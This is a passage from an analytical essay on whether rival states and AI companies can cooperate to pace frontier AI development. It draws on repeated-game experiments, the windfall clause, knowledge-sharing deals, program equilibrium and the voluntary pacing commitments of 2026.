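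Patience can be exploited, however. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers a punishment from tit-for-two-tats, except by accident. Fudenberg and colleagues found almost nobody doing this. They also calculated that, in the group with the highest benefit, the best exploitative strategy they considered would have earned only 0.2 per cent more than the best cooperative one, so participants had little reason to discover it. A government with a team of analysts and much more to gain would probably look harder for defections its rival would excuse.

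In that experiment both players saw the same evidence. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested what happens when players see different evidence. They had 206 people at New York University play a prisoner's dilemma with a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. One group saw their partner's actual moves. The other two saw signals about those moves that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. In one of these groups both players saw both signals, and in the other each player saw only the signal about their partner. Expected payoffs were the same in all three groups.

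| What players saw | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's actual moves | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals, shown to both players | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy signals, each seen by one player | 61% | 46% |

People with private, unreliable evidence cooperated as much as those who saw everything. This is surprising because, in theory, private monitoring supports cooperation only through delicately balanced random strategies. People who all saw the same noisy signals cooperated most, and over all rounds they cooperated significantly more than people with accurate information. Other experiments have found that noise reduces cooperation, so this difference may not generalize. With only four sessions per group, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences between private signals and the other two arrangements.

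Under the most common cooperative strategies, players with accurate information punished a defection at once, while players with either kind of noisy signal excused a single bad report. Players with private signals were less willing to resume cooperation after a punishment than those with shared signals. In the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that these changes in strategy reduced the damage from noise.

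In Wolitzky's two-round example, excusing a bad report destroys cooperation, because a rival that expects to be excused has no reason to cooperate. The participants avoided this by excusing the first bad report but not a series of them, which requires enough rounds for a series to occur.

### From students to states

The payoffs in these experiments resemble those in the running example. In the example, a player gains 0.7 by racing against a pacer, and mutual pacing is worth 1.5 more than mutual racing, a ratio of 0.47. The ratio was 0.36 in New York, and 0.33 and 0.67 in the two most cooperative payoff schemes at Harvard. The experiments' chances of another round, 90 and 87.5 per cent, are close to the example's discount factor of 0.9.

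The main difference is that defection was easy to detect in these experiments. A deliberate defection showed up seven times out of eight at Harvard and nine times out of ten in New York. In Gan's model, the agreement rests on a 32 per cent chance of detecting a secret build in time. The experiments show that people can cope with false alarms and occasional misses, but they don't show whether people can cooperate when most cheating goes unseen. Aoyagi and colleagues mention an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama that comes closer to that situation. Its private signals were correct either 90 or 60 per cent of the time, and people cooperated less when the signals were less accurate.

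Participants also had a lot of practice. The Harvard players each played about 11 games in most conditions and spent an average of 1.3 seconds on each decision. In New York, players saw the full record of both sides' moves after every game and could learn how often a bad signal had been a mistake. Rival governments would have only one race to learn from and might never find out whether an alarm had been false.

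The players had little to lose, with average earnings of about $22 at Harvard and $33 in New York. No move could end the game or harm anyone else. A player who excuses a first defection in the laboratory loses a few points, but doing the same could be disastrous in a race that one side can win outright. A country that ignored the first alarm would give the builder a second round. In the earlier illustration of a decisive build, where a project has a 25 per cent chance of finishing in each round, that would raise its chance of finishing to 44 per cent.

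The laboratory results are therefore more useful as comparisons than as predictions. We can reasonably expect people to excuse more apparent violations when they know the evidence is unreliable, and to cooperate less when the temptation to cheat is large compared with the benefit of cooperation. We should not expect states to pace 46 or 58 per cent of the time. The Harvard findings also seem solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, records one replication, which succeeded.

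Most of these experiments involve two players, while an AI race may have several. Aoyagi and colleagues describe work by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people in groups of 6 or 14 met a different partner in each round and knew nothing about what happened in other pairs. The participants could not sustain cooperation, even in groups where it was theoretically possible. A laboratory that suspects one of its rivals of defecting but doesn't know which one would be in a similar position, since it could retaliate against rivals that had kept their word.

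Business cartels offer some evidence about experienced players with a lot of money at stake. According to research that Aoyagi and colleagues cite, the companies that fixed the prices of citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share their sales figures. This gave them evidence of cheating that every member could see, so they didn't have to rely on their own guesses like the participants with private signals. They also bought from each other to transfer profits, which let them compensate one another without starting a price war.

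## What can projects do that depends less on watching one another?

Monitoring deters a secret build through the risk of discovery. Rivals could instead change the payoffs so that a project gains less from building in secret, even if nobody would notice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs. The table applies each factor separately to the running example.

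| Factor | Meaning | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each player is more confident that the other will pace | None by itself, because racing is better whatever the other does |
| Shared upside | Mutual pacing is worth more | If R rises above 3.2, the game becomes a stag hunt |
| Low exposure | Pacing while the other races costs less | If S rises above 1.0, a player no longer gains by racing in self-defence |
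| Low advantage | Racing while the other paces gains less | If T falls below 2.5, the game becomes a stag hunt |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse | If P falls below 0.6, a player no longer gains by racing in self-defence |

Trust starts to matter once another change has made being the only one to race worse than mutual pacing. After that, trust and incentives reinforce each other, because a company with less to gain from cheating is easier to trust. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can build up in the same way.

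### Sharing the prize

A promise to share the prize lowers the winner's payoff and raises the loser's. Suppose the countries in the running example agree that a sole winner will give the loser 22 per cent of the strategic control. The winner's payoff, T, falls from 3.2 to 2.5, and the loser's, S, rises from 0.6 to 1.3. If the share is any larger, each country does better by pacing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to build in secret.

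For companies, the best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. A company that signs it promises to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team can overtake its rival by cutting its safety level. They call the share of the prize that firms pledge τ. A second number, here called b, measures how bad a firm thinks it is for the prize to go to charity. It runs from 0, as good as keeping the money, to 1, as bad as a disaster. The clause lowers the enmity between the firms from e to

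e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τb).

In the earlier case, e is 1, one firm is ahead by 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If b is 0.4 and both firms have pledged 80 per cent of the prize, the leader can be completely safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.68, while the other firm's rises from 0 to 0.48. The trailing firm could still win by secretly cutting its safety to just below 0.7, but its payoff would stay at about 0.48, so it has no reason to do so.

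Firms could also sign before they know who is ahead. With an e of 1 and a µ of 2, the race is worth 0.29 to each firm. If both pledge the whole prize, neither cares who wins, so both are completely safe and each gets 1 − b. They gain from signing as long as b is below 0.71. If e is 0.5, the race is less dangerous and the limit falls to 0.42. The clause is easiest to agree on when the race is most dangerous, though Bova and colleagues advise against making it more dangerous to get firms to sign. They suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that firms don't wait for others to sign first.

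The clause is weakest after the race, when the winner has to pay. Bova and colleagues show that firms would seldom want to leave it after learning who is ahead, though the leader would prefer a smaller pledge. But a firm that has already won gains nothing from the safety the clause produced. They acknowledge that such a firm might also be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

A promise to share control does less to deter a secret builder that doubts it will have to keep the promise. If a country in the running example saw only a 50 per cent chance that it would have to share control, the promised share would need to be 44 per cent instead of 22 to deter it. If it saw less than a 22 per cent chance, even a promise to hand over all control would not deter it. Sharing the prize therefore suits a race whose winner would still have to obey courts, but it does little to prevent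 the breakout that Aschenbrenner and Ash fear.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A promise is easier to believe if the other side can still respond when somebody breaks it. In their draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the leader in an AI race regularly shares some of its knowledge and the laggard gives up trying to build the decisive system.

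In one model of a race between two states, a state that does research may make a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery could be the decisive one. The states can agree that only the leader does research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard an older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader is then certain to finish first, the laggard receives tested knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, they race from then on.

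The deal lasts because the laggard always stays close enough to threaten a race. If the leader paid in cash instead, the gap would keep growing until the laggard had no realistic chance of catching up, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before it fell that far behind. The leader would foresee that too and stop paying earlier, and so on back to the first payment. Cash can still work if discoveries are so rare that the payments would last a very long time.

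Whether the deal works depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive. The deal works if the leader is ahead by exactly two discoveries. If it is ahead by only one, the laggard would rather race. If it is ahead by three or more, the leader isn't worried enough to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Lowering the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1 makes the deal impossible at any gap, because the leader then has too little to fear from a race.

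Two versions of the deal test how much it depends on monitoring. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if the research causes an accident. In the other, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree that it will share one at fixed intervals. Both deals can hold, particularly if the decisive discovery is probably a long way off. A laggard may prefer to keep to the deal even if nobody could catch it cheating, because secret research is expensive and the leader shares its discoveries for free.

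This is some of the best theoretical evidence that cooperation can survive without monitoring, but each version hides only one side's behaviour, so neither covers a race in which both sides can cheat unseen. The race in the Goldilocks example would last 25 periods on average if only the leader did research. Close to the finish, the laggard can expect few further gifts and has a better chance of winning with one secret discovery. It also has to accept from the start that its rival will have the decisive system, which is hard for a government that expects defeat to be permanent.

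Stafford and Trager's historical model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

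It is hard to say how much the help contributed. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found that countries receiving it were more likely to seek weapons, although one of the studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. The help was also no substitute for inspections, since Iraq was a member of the treaty throughout its secret programme.

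### Building the system together

Rivals could end the race by merging. In 2018, OpenAI conditionally promised to do so. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Askell et al.). A rival that believed this would have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and nobody could test the promise until the race was nearly over.

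States have considered joint ownership of a dangerous technology before. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a committee wrote for the US State Department, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national plants whose permitted work closely resembled the first steps towards a bomb. If only the authority were allowed to do such work, anyone else doing it would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. The United States took a modified version of the proposal to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

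A joint AI project would simplify inspection in the same way. If only that project were allowed to train frontier models, any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, and inspectors would not need the detailed accounts of computing power described earlier to decide whether the run was for safety or capabilities.

Members of a joint project would still need to search for undeclared chips, and a hidden project might be more dangerous than it would be without a merger. In Gan's model, a follower building in secret slows down as it runs out of the leader's ideas to copy. A member building in secret would keep receiving new ideas, because its own scientists would be helping to develop them in the joint project. Members would also have to check that none of them could copy the finished model or seize the data centre that ran it. A merger therefore moves part of the monitoring problem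 inside the project, and countries that stay out can still race.

### Cooperating without observing anything

Some theorists argue that players could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma even if neither could ever see what the other had done. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter set out this idea in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called it superrationality. He reasoned that if a problem has one rational answer, two rational players will both find it and so make the same choice. Since both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, rational players should cooperate.

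Hofstadter tried the idea on 20 friends and acquaintances. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Six people cooperated and 14 defected. Each defector earned $43 in total and each cooperator $15. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

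The argument works even if the players are not identical. In the running example, a country that treats its own choice as evidence of its rival's does better to pace if it thinks the two choices are at least 63 per cent likely to match.

The standard objection is that one country's choice does not cause the other's. Whatever the rival has decided, racing still gains 0.7 or 0.4. The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma raises the same disagreement as Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the box if it expected the person to leave the $1,000, and nothing if it did not. Taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking the box alone, yet the people who take only the box usually get the $1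 million. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner's choice serves as the prediction of the other's. Lewis thought a rational person should take the $1,000, and should therefore defect, however alike the two prisoners are.

Superrationality would be hard to apply to an AI race even if Lewis is wrong. A leader and a laggard face different problems, and their governments may reason differently. Each government would need good evidence of how its rival thinks, which is at least as hard to get as evidence about the rival's chips. Most of Hofstadter's friends defected, even though they had far more in common than rival states do.

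The argument is much stronger for computer programs, which can be exact copies. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that chooses for it and can read the other program's code. If both submit a program that paces when the other program is identical to it and races otherwise, both pace and get 2.5. A player who submits anything else faces a rival that races, and so gets at most 1.0. Mutual pacing is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, with no later punishment.

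The original construction is fragile because even a trivial difference between the programs, such as an extra space, leads both to race. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code looks quite different.

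In both versions, the players still need to know that the published program is the one in control. A government could publish a peaceful program and let its officials overrule it, or run a second project on other chips. To deter this, its rival would need at least a 32 per cent chance of detecting the deception in time, as in Gan's agreement game. Checking the program would mean checking which code ran on the declared chips and searching for undeclared ones, so the players would again depend on verification.

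### The voluntary steps of 2026

During 2026 several companies and their employees took steps that rivals might read as signs of restraint. These steps count as what Kydd calls costly signals only if an insincere company would be reluctant to imitate them.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company sincerely wants to pace its development. If 80 per cent of sincere companies and 60 per cent of insincere ones would announce a short delay, an announcement would raise the rival's estimate only to 57 per cent. If outsiders could confirm the delay, and 80 per cent of sincere companies but only 10 per cent of insincere ones would carry it out, the estimate would rise to 89 per cent.

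By this standard, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is weak evidence about companies. In it, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter now has 1,386 signatures. A rival can check the names, but signing does not commit any employer to slow down, and the signatories write that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory adds that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. The letter is stronger evidence about employees, and a company with many worried employees may find it harder to keep a build secret.

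Anthropic's delay was a more concrete step. In November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls this a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

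The AI Futures Project disagrees, estimating in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, the delay is also a poor signal of sincerity, because an insincere company could accept it too. Investors do not seem to have seen it as a great sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI*, though investors were also reacting to everything else in the announcement.

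A rival could not easily check the delay from outside, because a data centre that is not pretraining one model may be running experiments for another. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm the delay if the company gave them access to the records and let them report their findings.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into stronger ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that this would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If outsiders can't see the company's logs, it could easily fake the wait, because using a model internally leaves no public trace.

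The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer absurdly small. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. A company can stop on its own without monitoring anyone, but if the others keep racing, this helps only if one more racer would add a lot of danger, as in the game of chicken.

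Amodei hopes to influence competitors without an agreement, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could reduce what a company loses by pacing itself when others don't, the factor Askell and colleagues call low exposure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that candidates may name a practice just to fit in, and that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Competition for staff can also reward only the kinds of care that outsiders can see.

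His plan for legislation would bind competitors as well. Its five parts are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed at which AI improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Gould and Bostock estimate that the lower end would gain about four months. A rival government could read such a law and might be able to see whether regulators enforced it. Support for a bill is much easier to fake, because a company can praise the bill in public and lobby against its details.

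The plan has also drawn accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that an established company is using the law to protect itself from competition. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the phrase. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic's support for regulation brought such accusations. But he does not want a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones or to shield compliant companies from lawsuits, and a company seeking protection from competition would probably want both. The rules might still favour large companies, which can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than small ones.

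The AI Futures Project mainly objects that a domestic law cannot provide enough time. It thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. It would prefer that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on the day of Amodei's essay. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the proposal, quotes their statement that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model in September and lost ground to competitors. If those competitors learned of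 the pause only in November, it could not have persuaded them to slow down before then.

A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a few days earlier, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, describes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-4 scored 0.91 in 2023, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.76 and an unreleased model 0.73. (Ordinary perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the scale must be a different one.)

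An evaluator could run this test on any model a company handed over, but the company could cheat by submitting a weaker version or hiding its best model. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate, but he argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour and can make it more capable without improving how well it predicts text. Publishing scores would have another drawback in a close race, because companies would see how near their rivals were.

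The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has more signatories but requires less of them. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A rival could check whether a signatory had published test results, but the signatory can decide that a test was not appropriate, and an incident it keeps secret may never be discovered.

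Voluntary schemes in other industries have had mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. Experts generally regard the nuclear scheme as more successful. This may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. No regulator can yet impose such penalties for breaking the promises in the Paris Call.
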